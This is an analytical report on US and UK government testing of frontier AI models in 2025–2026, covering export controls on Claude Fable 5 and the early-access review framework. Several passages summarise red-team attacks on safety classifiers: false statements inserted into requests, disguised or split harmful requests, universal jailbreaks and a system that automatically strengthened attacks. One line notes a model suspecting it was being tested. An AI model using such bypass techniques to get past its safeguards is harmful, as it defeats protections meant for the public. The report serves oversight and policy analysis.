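Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes what the company gave the testers. They received early versions of the classifiers, copies of the models with levels of protection ranging from none to full, and internal documents on how the safeguards worked, their known weaknesses and exactly which requests Anthropic prohibited.

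The testers could first develop an attack on an unprotected model, then adapt it to increasingly strong protections. They could also see the classifiers' scores as they worked, so unlike an ordinary attacker, who learns only that an attempt has failed, they could tell which failed attempts came closest to succeeding and build on those. During critical phases, the company and the institutes were in contact every day.

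The government teams found that inserting certain false statements into the text could get a request past the classifiers entirely. Other attacks disguised harmful requests or broke them into harmless-looking pieces. The teams also found universal jailbreaks, which work on many different dangerous requests, and built a system that automatically turned a weak attack into a strong one.

Anthropic patched the first weakness and improved its detection of disguised requests. A patch for one of the universal jailbreaks would have stopped that attack but not others like it, so the company redesigned the structure of its safeguards. It was still using the results of the automated attacks to make improvements when it published its account in September 2025.

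CAISI did similar work with OpenAI in July 2025 on ChatGPT Agent, a product that can operate a web browser and other software for its user. CyberScoop, a cybersecurity news site, reported that the work revealed two new vulnerabilities. OpenAI said an attacker who combined them with a trick that hijacks the agent could have taken control of the computer session and impersonated the user on other websites. The attack worked about half the time, and OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day.

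The institutes describe the work in much the same way as the companies. The AI Security Institute's *How we’re working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* describes it as a way to inform governments about AI's risks and help developers strengthen their systems. All the parties had reasons to present the work as a success, and Anthropic gave no figures for how often the attacks worked before and after its repairs. Still, a company gains little by admitting that outsiders could bypass its filters, and it is unlikely to redesign them just to please a partner. The accounts are good evidence that the testers found real problems, but weaker evidence of how safe the repaired systems were, especially since some of the flaws were found only after release.

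### Who uses the results

Developers benefit most directly from the tests, because they can fix the specific flaws found. Security agencies learn what attackers may soon be able to do. US agencies can also take part in the tests through the TRAINS Taskforce, and UK AISI works with Britain's National Cyber Security Centre.

The British institute also has ready access to ministers, because its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, is the prime minister's AI adviser. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* summarises its test results for the public, and the UK government says it will use the report to inform policy. American regulators may eventually use test results too. In his AI Action Plan of July 2025, President Trump told them to explore using evaluations when they apply existing laws to AI. Claims Journal (2026) suggests that CAISI's wider testing could lead to new enforcement of those laws.

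None of these users has to act on what the institutes find. Neither institute can require a developer to hand over a model, delay its release or repair it. In American car safety, by contrast, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration crash-tests cars itself, publishes the data and sets national standards.

Even when the US government intervenes, it may pay little attention to its own testers. CAISI tested Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 in the summer of 2026, but Transformer reports that CAISI played only a peripheral part in the decisions to block Fable 5 and delay GPT-5.6. Senior White House and Treasury officials had much more influence.

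Transformer also notes that the safety documents for GPT-5.6 and for Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models list several vulnerabilities found by UK AISI and none found by CAISI. This difference fits with the institutes' budgets, but it isn't a reliable measure of CAISI's work, because CAISI can test in classified settings and a company could not publish a classified finding.

### CAISI stops publishing

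CAISI's influence depended partly on its public reports. One described serious security weaknesses in models from the Chinese company DeepSeek, which gave businesses a reason to be careful with them. On June 9, 2026, Amrith Ramkumar reported in *The Wall Street Journal* that Trump administration officials had told CAISI to pause public reports on its model reviews while the government carried out a new executive order on AI, according to the summary in Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*.

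The order, signed a week earlier, directed the Treasury and two security agencies to develop a classified process for measuring models' cyber abilities. One of those agencies, the National Security Agency (NSA), may decide when to share the assessments with developers and researchers. The order therefore moved part of the work towards agencies that publish very little. CAISI kept testing models, but the public could no longer see its findings.

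Senator Ted Budd, a Republican from North Carolina, wrote to the White House asking it to let CAISI resume publishing research "to the extent possible". He supports a role for the NSA but argues that published findings help other researchers, make American AI more competitive and help businesses avoid unsafe Chinese models (Office of Senator Ted Budd, *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models*, 2026).

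There are good reasons to keep some results secret. A report that explains how a model breaks into a common operating system could help criminals do the same, and classified test questions lose their value once they leak. These reasons apply to methods and particular flaws, so CAISI could still publish a model's general level of ability, or whether its safeguards withstood an attack, as the British institute often does.

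The pause seems to have had at least one exception. In July 2026, UK AISI posted on its website a joint assessment with CAISI of Kimi K3, a Chinese model. The two institutes found that it trailed the leading closed American models in cyber capability. But ABC News reported in November that CAISI had stopped publishing its research, and that members of Congress had been asking why since August.

In April 2026 the White House removed CAISI's new director, Collin Burns, four days after he started. Transformer attributes his removal partly to the administration's hostility towards Anthropic, where Burns had worked as a researcher. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned after a few months, and the head of NIST became acting director.

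In October the administration planned to move three senior CAISI officials to the White House, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), which cited a report by The Information. A White House official attributed the move to poor coordination with the Commerce Department. Critics told the Associated Press that political appointees might alter or suppress findings, while others thought that being closer to the president could bring CAISI more influence and money. Both could happen, because more influence would give officials and companies stronger reasons to try to shape CAISI's findings. Outsiders cannot check whether anyone has shaped them while the results remain secret.

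### Washington asks to test first

In September 2026, Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.1 without submitting it to UK AISI. According to Jones (2026), in *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute*, this was the first time the company had bypassed the British testers. Anthropic said the model was available only to a group of American organisations and that the company was working with the US government to widen access.

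Politico's Sophia Cai and Joseph Bambridge reported a likely reason on September 24. The White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with the British institute until the US government had tested them. A British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg the next day. The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director (Stan, 2026, *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*). A senior official told Politico that the government wanted to make sure American systems were secure before developers shared the models with partners, and that this had been its policy "with every new frontier model".

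The official's reasoning makes some sense for a model that is very good at finding software flaws. Whoever has the model first can repair weaknesses before anyone else knows about them, and each additional group with access makes a leak slightly more likely. But British hospitals and banks use much of the same software as American ones, and the UK institute has a strong record of finding problems in safeguards. If the US review ended only shortly before release, British testers would have little time to find flaws the Americans had missed.

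The White House's request was not legally binding, but Anthropic had reason to take it seriously. Earlier that year, the government had blocked the company from releasing its latest models to foreign nationals.

On October 11 the *Telegraph* reported that the administration had reversed the restriction, so American developers could again give the British institute early access. *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026), a Reuters account carried by the Straits Times, interpreted the change as a softer approach to international work on AI safety. UK AISI has since reported tests of a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2, in which the model often suspected that it was being tested.

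### What voluntary access buys

Supporters of voluntary testing can point to Anthropic, which in 2025 gave government red teams unprotected models, a list of known weaknesses and live scores from its defences, and kept in daily contact with them during critical phases. A law could require a company to hand over a model and its documents, but it would be harder to make engineers volunteer their concerns, particularly if the same agency could use their answers to fine the company or stop a release. Anthropic found that long collaborations uncovered more complex flaws than single evaluations did.

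But the example comes from a company that wanted the help, so it isn't evidence of how a reluctant developer would behave. Voluntary testing is likely to work best with companies that already take safety seriously, since a developer with something to hide can decline. An institute that depends on developers' goodwill may also hesitate to publish a damaging result, for fear of losing access to the next model. There is no public evidence that either institute has softened a finding for this reason, but the secrecy of the agreements would make it hard to detect.

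A government could require developers by law to provide a minimum level of access and still invite them to share more voluntarily. The European Commission's new power to conduct its own evaluations of models should eventually show whether companies become less open with an authority that can also punish them.

The events of 2026 also show that governments, as well as developers, can end a voluntary arrangement. Anthropic had worked with UK AISI for more than a year when the US government asked it to hold back new models, and CAISI could no longer speak publicly because of a decision by its own government. A British law might not have helped much in the first case, because it would most naturally apply to models on sale in Britain, and Mythos 5.1 was available only to American organisations.

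The AI Security and Innovation Act, which a US House committee considered in June 2026, would write CAISI's existing role into law and raise its funding to $20 million. According to Transformer, this would make it harder for a hostile administration to get rid of the centre, and might help it attract staff. The bill would mostly preserve what CAISI already does, so developers could still refuse to take part in testing. It also calls for a study of whether the centre should have more powers.

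## The withdrawal and return of Claude Fable 5

CAISI has no power to keep a model off the market, but in June 2026 its parent, the US Commerce Department, used export law to restrict Claude Fable 5 three days after Anthropic released it. Anthropic then took the model offline for everyone. Shortly before the restriction, researchers at Amazon had found a way past some of the model's safeguards.

### From release to shutdown in four days

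Anthropic released two versions of the same model on June 9. Claude Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a few trusted partners in Project Glasswing, a programme in which organisations use Anthropic's models to find and fix flaws in their own software. Claude Fable 5 was for general use and had classifiers that blocked most hacking-related requests.

Before the launch, the US government, UK AISI, private firms and Anthropic's own staff spent thousands of hours attacking Fable 5's safeguards. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), none of them found a universal jailbreak. Miami Herald's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* reports that a person close to Anthropic told Reuters the government had approved the release. A source in Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended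 Anthropic's Fable* said only that Anthropic had told the government about the launch several times and that the government had not objected.

Amazon, which has invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic, tested Fable 5 after its release. Its researchers found a way to make the model do some software-security work that its safeguards were supposed to block. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that Amazon promptly told Anthropic. On June 11, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, also mentioned the finding to White House officials during a call about something else. The officials encouraged him to tell Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. He did so that day and added that he was worried about the hacking abilities of all the leading models. Axios reported that at least five other companies also called senior officials that evening or the next morning.

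Accounts of Friday, June 12 differ. An Anthropic source told Axios that the government called at 1 p.m. and gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down, citing a "national security threat" without further details. An administration official said that colleagues had already spent hours that day trying to persuade Anthropic to pull Fable 5. In both accounts, Anthropic had less than a day's notice. In Herrera and Nolan's account, the company could either fix the bypass or remove the models. Officials later described export controls as a last resort, according to IAPP's *The global implications of the White House's export controls on Anthropic*.

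Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's letter arrived at 5:21 p.m. Anthropic now needed a licence to give any foreign national, anywhere in the world, access to either model, and faced criminal and civil penalties if it did not comply. By about 10 p.m. both models were offline.

Lutnick wrote that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern might obtain the models. But he did not explain why the restrictions were necessary, according to a Bloomberg report carried in News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). Anthropic said that the government had given it only verbal evidence of a bypass. The company had seen a report that it believed was the basis for the order, but it had no written government analysis to respond to.

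The bypass was probably not the only reason for the order, and Amazon's finding explains the order's timing better than its severity. *White House's export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* (Albergotti, 2026) cites a person familiar with the matter who said officials also suspected that a China-linked group had used Mythos. Herrera and Nolan, drawing on *The Washington Post*, report that Anthropic had added about 50 organisations to a list of 111 that the government had approved for access. One was a South Korean telecommunications company that officials suspected of ties to China. The NSA was already pressing for emergency export controls before Fable 5 came out. The administration had also blacklisted Anthropic earlier in the year, after the company refused to let the military use its models for domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons.

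### How an export rule reached every user

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) decides which exports of goods, software and technology need a licence. It can send a single company an "is informed" letter, which imposes a licence requirement immediately and without public consultation. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) notes that BIS had previously used such letters to block sales of advanced chips to China.

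Lutnick relied on two powers, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 allows interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. A separate regulation lets BIS require a licence if there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence users in certain countries.

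Export law also applies inside the United States. When a company releases controlled technology to a foreign person there, the law treats the release as an export to that person's home country, called a "deemed export". A foreign person is, broadly, anyone who is neither a US citizen nor a lawful permanent resident. The order therefore covered a Canadian on a work visa in Ohio as well as one in Toronto, and it also covered some of Anthropic's own staff.

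Shutting out everyone was the only quick way for Anthropic to be sure of complying with the order. Blocking foreign internet addresses would not have worked, because an address shows a user's location, not their nationality. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, and the order took effect immediately. Even a check at login would have missed many users. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* points out that businesses build models into internal tools and automated agents, so a foreign employee may use a model through a program that sends the request.

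Lawyers disagreed about whether the department had the power to do this. When someone uses Fable 5, the model stays on a server and the user receives only its answers. Mayer Brown cites three BIS opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, that treat remote use of cloud software as outside export controls. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill to extend the controls to remote access. The bill would have been unnecessary if BIS already had that power.

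The government could argue that remote access gives away the technology itself, because a rival can train its own model on the answers. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* finds this unpersuasive. The deemed-export rule excludes object code, the machine-readable form of a program, even though a skilled engineer can sometimes reconstruct the source code from it. By the same reasoning, the possibility of copying a model from its answers probably doesn't make providing those answers a controlled release. Rozenshtein suggests that particular answers might count as controlled technology, for example if they helped someone build tools for cyberattacks. That theory would fit an order about dangerous answers better than one covering all use of two models. The government's case is strongest for model weights, which ordinary users never receive.

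A customer with employees in Canada sued on June 23, arguing that the order exceeded the department's authority. The department withdrew the controls a week later. Even a legally weak order can take a model off the market, because a company that faces criminal penalties and has only hours to comply must obey before contesting the order.

BIS did not consult other departments either. Its head, Jeffrey Kessler, told a House hearing in July that "is informed" letters did not require formal approval from the State, Defense and Energy departments, which review export licence applications (S&P Global, 2026).

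### What the bypass showed

On June 30, Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) set out the company's evidence. Amazon's researchers had used the bypass to find several software vulnerabilities, and for one of them Fable 5 had also written code showing how an attacker could exploit it. When Anthropic gave the same tasks to other models, many less capable ones found the same vulnerabilities, including its own Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7. All eight models it tested on the exploit could reproduce the demonstration, including Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from the previous year.

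Anthropic said that the bypass had worked only on requests in a "safety margin", meaning requests that are probably harmless but that its classifiers block because they do not look clearly safe. The company had made this margin wider for Fable 5 than for any earlier model. A bypass can defeat the classifier on these requests without giving an attacker anything dangerous.

Katie Moussouris, who runs the security company Luta Security and sits on a Commerce Department advisory committee, read Amazon's report at Anthropic's request. She told Axios that the government's response seemed "way out of line with what's actually in the research report". She argued in Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense* that the researchers had got the model to do ordinary defensive work, and that blocking it would make the model worse at repairing software. More than 80 cybersecurity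 executives and experts signed an open letter asking Lutnick to lift the controls. Moussouris believed she was the only outside expert who had read the report, so the letter is better evidence of how much defenders valued the models than of how serious the finding was.

The administration saw the matter differently. White House adviser David Sacks said that the bypass enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon" and that Anthropic had put its consumer product ahead of safety, according to Rozenshtein. A source familiar with the government's thinking accused the company of a "lack of seriousness" and told Axios that the order would never have happened if Anthropic had moved to fix the problem or pause access instead of dismissing the problem as isolated.

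The two sides were partly making different comparisons. Anthropic compared the results of one bypass with what other models could do. An administration official compared the models' full abilities, telling Axios that other models were not national security threats because they did not surpass the bar Mythos had set. The official's concern is reasonable, since Fable 5 is Mythos 5 with stronger safeguards, and a gap in those safeguards matters more than a similar gap in a weaker model. Anthropic's comparison also can't rule out that the same bypass would let Fable 5 do more than other models on harder problems, because every model passed the test.

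But officials published no evidence that the bypass gave access to those stronger abilities. At the July hearing, Kessler said the order "wasn't based on a phone call" but on the government's evaluation of the risks. When asked whether BIS had done its own analysis, he pointed to CAISI, which reportedly played only a peripheral part in the decision. Anthropic says that CAISI's researchers later tested both the new safeguards and the ones Fable 5 had when the department restricted it, and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. On the public evidence, the finding justified a repair, and perhaps a short pause, but not the withdrawal of both models.

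Anthropic considered the behaviour low-risk but still trained a new classifier, which blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases. When a request is blocked, Fable 5 notifies the user and passes the request to the less capable Opus 4.8. The new classifier also flags harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging, which partly supports Moussouris's warning that any fix would hamper defenders. Anthropic did not say how much more often this happens, so it is hard to tell whether the fix was worth the inconvenience.

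### A scale for judging jailbreaks

Comparing a model with existing tools matters because withdrawing it prevents harm only if attackers can't easily get the same help elsewhere. If eight other models can write the same exploit, removing Fable 5 hardly slows an attacker, while defenders lose a tool for finding and fixing flaws.

Anthropic, Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other Glasswing partners began drafting a common scale for such judgements. The draft that Anthropic published scores a jailbreak on four criteria:

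| Criterion | What it measures | Low score | High score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | How far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools | Widely available tools or weaker models can do the same | The output matches expert work or greatly speeds up experts |
| Breadth | How many targets or kinds of attack the technique works for | It works on a single vulnerability | It works across many targets and methods |
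| Ease of weaponization | How much effort it takes to turn the technique into a working attack | It needs skilled prompting and many attempts | It works on the first or second try |
| Discoverability | How easily an attacker can learn the technique | Finding it takes months of specialist work, or a trusted reporter keeps it secret | It is already public |

Capability gain depends on the hacking skill of the people an output helps, so an output that helps only beginners scores lower than one that helps experts. Ease of weaponization depends instead on how much skill with language models a jailbreak requires, such as knowing how to word a request. A jailbreak could therefore produce expert-level attack code and still score low on ease, because few people could get the jailbreak to work.

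The four scores combine into a level from 0 (informational) to 4 (critical), and each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below. If capability gain is zero, assessors stop scoring and rate the jailbreak 0, however easy it is to use. Otherwise, they may raise the calculated level, for instance if the jailbreak has revealed a new critical flaw in widely used software or if no repair is possible soon, but they may not lower it.

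A jailbreak's rating depends on what other tools can already do at the time. Anthropic gives the example of Log4Shell, a serious software flaw that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that let a model find the flaw then, before any other tool could, would have received a high rating. Finding it today gives an attacker no advantage, because every security scanner detects it.

Judged by Anthropic's evidence, Amazon's finding would score 0. This is convenient for Anthropic, which proposed the scale during the dispute and built its own main argument into the first criterion. The criterion is still useful, because anyone calling the finding serious would have to name something the jailbroken model could do that other available tools could not. But the baseline rises with each new release. If several companies released equally dangerous models, each could correctly say that a jailbreak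 of its own model added little. The scale can help a government decide whether one jailbreak justifies urgent action, but not whether the models already on the market are safe enough.

### Approval in two stages

Anthropic's technical staff went to Washington that weekend. On June 18, four House members from both parties sent Lutnick twelve questions. Their letter, Office of Rep. Liccardo's *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (2026), asked whether unrestricted models had the same capability, whether the department had evaluated all models against one standard, and what Anthropic would have to do to restore access.

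On June 26 Lutnick partly lifted the controls. Anthropic could again provide Mythos 5 to more than 100 American institutions, according to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026). Their foreign employees and Anthropic's could use it too. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reported that Lutnick kept the right to change the list of institutions "at any time". Fable 5 stayed offline, so the version with fewer safeguards came back first. This makes sense because the government knew who would be using Mythos 5, while Fable 5's safeguards had to hold against anyone with an account.

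Lutnick withdrew the remaining controls on June 30, and Fable 5 returned worldwide on July 1. He wrote in a letter that Anthropic had agreed to detect and address security risks proactively, work with the government on protocols for these and future models, and report malicious activity (Sobhan, *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*, 2026). He could reimpose the controls if circumstances changed or the company broke its commitments. *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026), by the law firm Spencer Fane, notes that the letter contains no criteria for doing so and no right to notice, a hearing or an appeal.

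### What Anthropic promised

Anthropic published its own, more detailed commitments the same day. Those on pre-release access apply to models that materially advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security. For these models, the company will:

- give designated government partners expanded early access to the model and its safeguards;
- let them run their own capability evaluations and test the safeguards before broad release;
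- assign technical staff to work with them during the tests.

Anthropic also promised to tell the government quickly about significant jailbreaks, share new safeguards for independent testing, provide computing power for joint research and help develop a voluntary standard for the industry. Some of these commitments continued earlier work. The company did not specify how much time the government would have to test a model, or promise to delay a release if the testers objected.

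Earlier access might not have prevented the June shutdown, since the government had already tested Fable 5 before its launch. The promise to report jailbreaks is more relevant, because Bessent learned of Amazon's finding through a call from Jassy. With a regular reporting channel and an agreed measure of severity, officials could have examined the evidence with Anthropic before deciding what to do.

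In its statement of June 12, Anthropic supported giving the government the power to block unsafe models through a legal process that was "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". At the July hearing, Representative Ami Bera, a California Democrat, asked whether the government could compel the next developer to come forward, since the president's June executive order made early access voluntary. Kessler replied that companies now knew BIS had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models".

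## The US early-access framework: voluntary in law, disputed in practice

The order Bera mentioned is Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on June 2, 2026, ten days before the Commerce Department restricted Anthropic's models. It called for a voluntary framework through which developers can show the government their most capable models before release. But within four weeks, OpenAI had limited a major release at the government's request, and critics on the left and right were calling the arrangement a licensing system.

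### What section 3 of the order sets up

The Federal Register published the full text of *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* in 2026. Section 3 gave the Treasury, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps protect civilian government networks, 60 days to complete two tasks.

They had to build a classified process for measuring how good AI models are at hacking, with a threshold above which a model counts as a "covered frontier model". The NSA director decides whether a model meets it after consulting other officials, including the National Cyber Director and the president's science adviser. The Commerce Department, which houses CAISI, has only an advisory role.

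The agencies also had to design a voluntary framework with AI developers. It has three steps:

1. A developer can ask the government whether a model under development is covered.
2. If it is, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "other trusted partners".
3. The developer and the government choose those partners together. The partners get early access, partly so that they can strengthen the cybersecurity of critical infrastructure.

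Press reports often described the 30 days as a review before public release. Just Security's *AI 'Regulation' in the Chokepoint State*, a legal analysis, points out that the period ends when trusted partners get the model, and that the order sets no limit on how long they may have it to themselves. Neil Chilson, a technology policy analyst whom Mowshowitz quotes in *Trump Signs Executive Order For AI Testing* (2026), noticed that the government also has no firm deadline for deciding whether a model is covered. The order therefore caps only the middle part of the wait:

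total wait = decision on coverage (no limit) + government access (up to 30 days) + partners' early access (no limit)

The threshold covers only hacking. A model that could help someone make a biological weapon but was poor at finding software flaws would not reach it. Section 3 also contains no duties after release, such as monitoring, incident reports or repeat tests.

A final clause prevents officials from treating section 3 as authority for a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". The clause restricts only the use of section 3, and another part of the order preserves the agencies' existing legal powers, including the export powers that the Commerce Department soon used against Anthropic. The order also creates no rights that a company can enforce in court, so a developer could not sue under it if the government took longer than 30 days.

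Trump had planned to sign an earlier draft on May 21 but called it off hours beforehand, reportedly after David Sacks, who had stepped down as the White House's AI czar in March, raised concerns. BGR, a Washington lobbying firm, found that the signed order cut the government's access from up to 90 days to up to 30. Some industry officials had wanted 14. BGR also found that the order added the Commerce Secretary to the officials whom the agencies must consult. The draft had listed the head of NIST but not the Secretary.

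Sacks called the shorter period "a game changer" because developers could now take part without delaying their releases. Mowshowitz agreed it was probably an improvement, since 90 days is longer than a product cycle. Sacks added that the order was meant for models with a big jump in hacking ability, such as Mythos, rather than routine updates. The published text contains no such limit, though the classified threshold might include one.

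### GPT-5.6 under a process that did not yet exist

OpenAI had GPT-5.6 ready before the framework was complete. Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* reports that the company had spent a month showing the model to the government, including in meetings between its chief executive, Sam Altman, and the White House. OpenAI knew it might have to release the model in stages, but it did not expect the government to approve each customer and limit the launch to about 20 companies. The preview began on those terms on June 26.

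OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) gives a milder account, saying that the company was starting, at the government's request, with a small group of partners "whose participation has been shared with the government". Sharing a list of customers notifies the government but doesn't require its approval. Records that came to light in the autumn fit Axios' version better.

The limits applied to all three versions of the model: Sol, the most capable, and the cheaper Terra and Luna. OpenAI said Terra's performance was competitive with GPT-5.5's, so restricting Terra probably improved security less than restricting Sol.

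OpenAI had concluded that Sol was below its Critical threshold for cybersecurity. In tests on the Chromium and Firefox browsers, Sol found bugs and some of the building blocks of an attack, but did not produce a complete working attack on its own. OpenAI also acknowledged that such tests can't capture every way people might use a model, and called Sol a "step change in capabilities". Some caution was therefore reasonable even on OpenAI's evidence.

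During the preview, CAISI ran further tests but had little influence on the final decision. OpenAI sent technical experts to Washington to answer questions. On July 7, a source told Axios that the administration had given OpenAI the "green light" (Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on OpenAI's GPT 5.6*). OpenAI released all three versions on July 9, 13 days after the preview began.

The requirements the model had to meet are unclear. Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026), written on the day the preview began, argued that nobody knew them, including the administration. Saif Khan, a technology adviser in the Biden administration, called the process an "almost vibes-based system" in remarks to Politico quoted by PYMNTS.

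OpenAI said it cooperated because this was the strongest path to a broad release within weeks. It did not want the process to become "the long-term default", saying that the process kept the best tools from users, businesses and the people who defend computer systems. A White House official disputed that the government had approved anything. "No such permission is required or granted," the official told Axios, adding that decisions about releases "rest entirely with the companies".

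The official was right that no law made OpenAI wait, but the company had planned an open launch and waited anyway. An OpenAI executive quoted in Just Security said the company would push for mandatory evaluations of advanced systems, so its complaint was about officials controlling access case by case, not about government testing.

### A finished framework that few people can read

The framework was due by August 1. On August 3 a White House official confirmed that it was complete, and Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) reported that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft. Officials went through the framework with invited companies the next day but did not plan to publish it.

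The order classifies the hacking benchmark but not the framework. The official told Axios that the White House would not share a document with everyone merely because it was unclassified. Test questions need to stay secret, but it is harder to see the danger in publishing how long a review takes, who conducts it or how a company becomes a trusted partner.

Most of what the public knows comes from people briefed on the August meetings. According to Axios' *Inside Trump's AI framework* (2026), the framework covers closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, but does not clearly define either term. If that is accurate, the framework may cover more than hacking, the only ability the order mentions. During the government's 30 days, only some employees may use the model, in a high-security environment that logs who has access. Officials from several offices take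 part in the review. They encouraged companies to submit models nearly ready for release, so that the tests apply to something close to the final product.

The framework exempts open models, whose weights anyone can download. This leaves a considerable gap. Testing before release matters more for open models than for closed ones, because a developer can't withdraw an open model once people have copied it. However, many leading open models are Chinese, and their developers would have little reason to volunteer even if the framework covered them. Mitchell (2026), in *Trump Admin Considering Expanding AI Framework to Open Models*, reported that officials told companies they were considering extending the framework to open models.

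The secrecy may deter companies that officials did not brief from taking part, because they know too little about the process, according to Semafor's *White House's AI framework close hold fuels industry concerns*. Americans for Responsible Innovation, a nonprofit that wants enforceable federal rules, objected on behalf of the public. It argued that the framework was a rulebook for keeping people safe and that "if only tech companies know what's in the rulebook, it doesn't work" (Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026)). In September more than two dozen organisations from the left and right asked the White House to publish the framework, as Gold (2026) reported in *Left-right coalition seeks release of White House AI framework*.

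### The lawsuit over the records

Protect Democracy, a nonprofit that campaigns against the concentration of presidential power, requested the framework in August under the Freedom of Information Act. It also asked which companies were taking part and what legal authority the government had. On September 1 it sued the Office of the National Cyber Director, the White House science office, and the Commerce and Treasury departments (Allen, 2026, *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*).

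The science office soon released 132 pages, but had blacked out nearly everything. In *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*, Marcus (2026) found little in them beyond the names of two officials involved in the discussions. Protect Democracy then narrowed its request, and the two sides reached an agreement in September. On October 30 the government nevertheless declined to release any of the 30 records it had found, Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) reports. They came to 60 pages:

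| Record | Length | Main reasons for withholding it |
|---|---|---|
| "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models", July 31 | 7 pages | National security, a cybersecurity law, and privileged internal deliberations |
| Draft executive order on AI security, May 24 | 7 pages | Privileged internal deliberations and legal advice |
| 28 messages to AI developers about trusted partners, June 25 to September 17 | 46 pages | National security, a cybersecurity law, and confidential business information |

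The national security exemption applies only to properly classified information. The official's remark in August implied that the framework was unclassified, which seems to conflict with the use of this exemption, although the government may have classified some or all of it later. Bot Mutiny found no court ruling on the government's reasons in the documents it reviewed.

The 28 messages on the list of withheld records identify partners "cleared for pre-release access to a covered model", according to Bot Mutiny's summary. The government says it drew the names from customer lists that developers had submitted, which suggests that developers proposed customers and officials decided which ones could have early access. The first message is dated the day before the GPT-5.6 preview and the partial return of Anthropic's Mythos 5, and the last is from mid-September, so the practice continued after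 the framework was finished. This doesn't contradict the White House's statement about public releases, but it does show that the government was giving permission for pre-release access.

When Protect Democracy asked for the legal authority behind the framework, the government pointed to the draft order from May, which includes legal discussions it won't disclose. So the public still has no explanation of that authority beyond the order itself.

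### Whether this amounts to licensing

*The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the progressive think tank Center for American Progress, makes the fullest case that the framework is de facto licensing. It argues that the administration now determines the standards for frontier models, who gets early access and when companies may release them, without explicit authority from Congress. On this view, the June order against Anthropic was an implicit threat to every other developer. People with quite different politics also describe the framework as licensing. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, which favours free markets, told Semafor that the administration was concocting a "behind-closed-doors de facto licensing regime".

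A developer that refuses to take part breaks no law. The Brennan Center's *Trump's Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026) considers what would happen if the 30 days ran out before the tests were finished, or if the two sides disagreed about a fix. The developer could apparently release the model anyway, but it would risk legal and financial trouble. The Commerce Department could try export controls again. The Defense Department could try to cut the company out of military supply chains, as it did with Anthropic in February after a dispute over contract terms. A federal judge found that decision unconstitutional, but a company suffers the damage while it waits for a ruling. A developer that refuses could also lose government contracts.

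The government has much less legal authority to compel developers than practical power to disrupt them. Just Security notes that the order cites no statute, and argues that without one, courts would quickly block a mandatory permit scheme. Export law is the closest substitute, and the export order against Anthropic showed that even a legally doubtful use of it can take a model offline within hours.

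However, the Anthropic case is less direct evidence of a threat than critics suggest, because Anthropic was not punished for refusing a test. It had given the government access before launch, and the dispute began over a bypass that Amazon found afterwards. The case did show that taking part offers no protection if officials later change their minds. Other developers may have paid more attention to the officials' claim that they acted because Anthropic would not fix the problem or pause access when asked. OpenAI received its own request two weeks later.

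In reply, the administration points to the clause that rules out mandatory licensing and insists that companies decide when to release their models. Sacks acknowledged that a voluntary programme could gradually turn into an "FDA for AI", a reference to the US medicines regulator, but did not believe Trump would allow it. That gives companies little assurance about 2029, when someone else will become president.

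A company might cooperate out of self-interest as well as fear. Just Security argues that a close partnership with the White House lets leading developers help write the rules, gain credibility from the government and put smaller competitors at a disadvantage. A company that joined for these reasons would behave much like one that joined under pressure, so participation alone can't show why it joined. The clearest test would be a case in which a developer turned down a request, released its model and faced no consequences, but the public record has no clear example.

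GPT-5.6 still fits the definition of de facto licensing. Altman announced the limited preview as "bad news" and said that OpenAI had been planning an open launch. The company waited until officials were satisfied. The evidence for later releases is thinner, because the messages about trusted partners show continuing control over early access but not whether any company had to wait for approval before a public launch.

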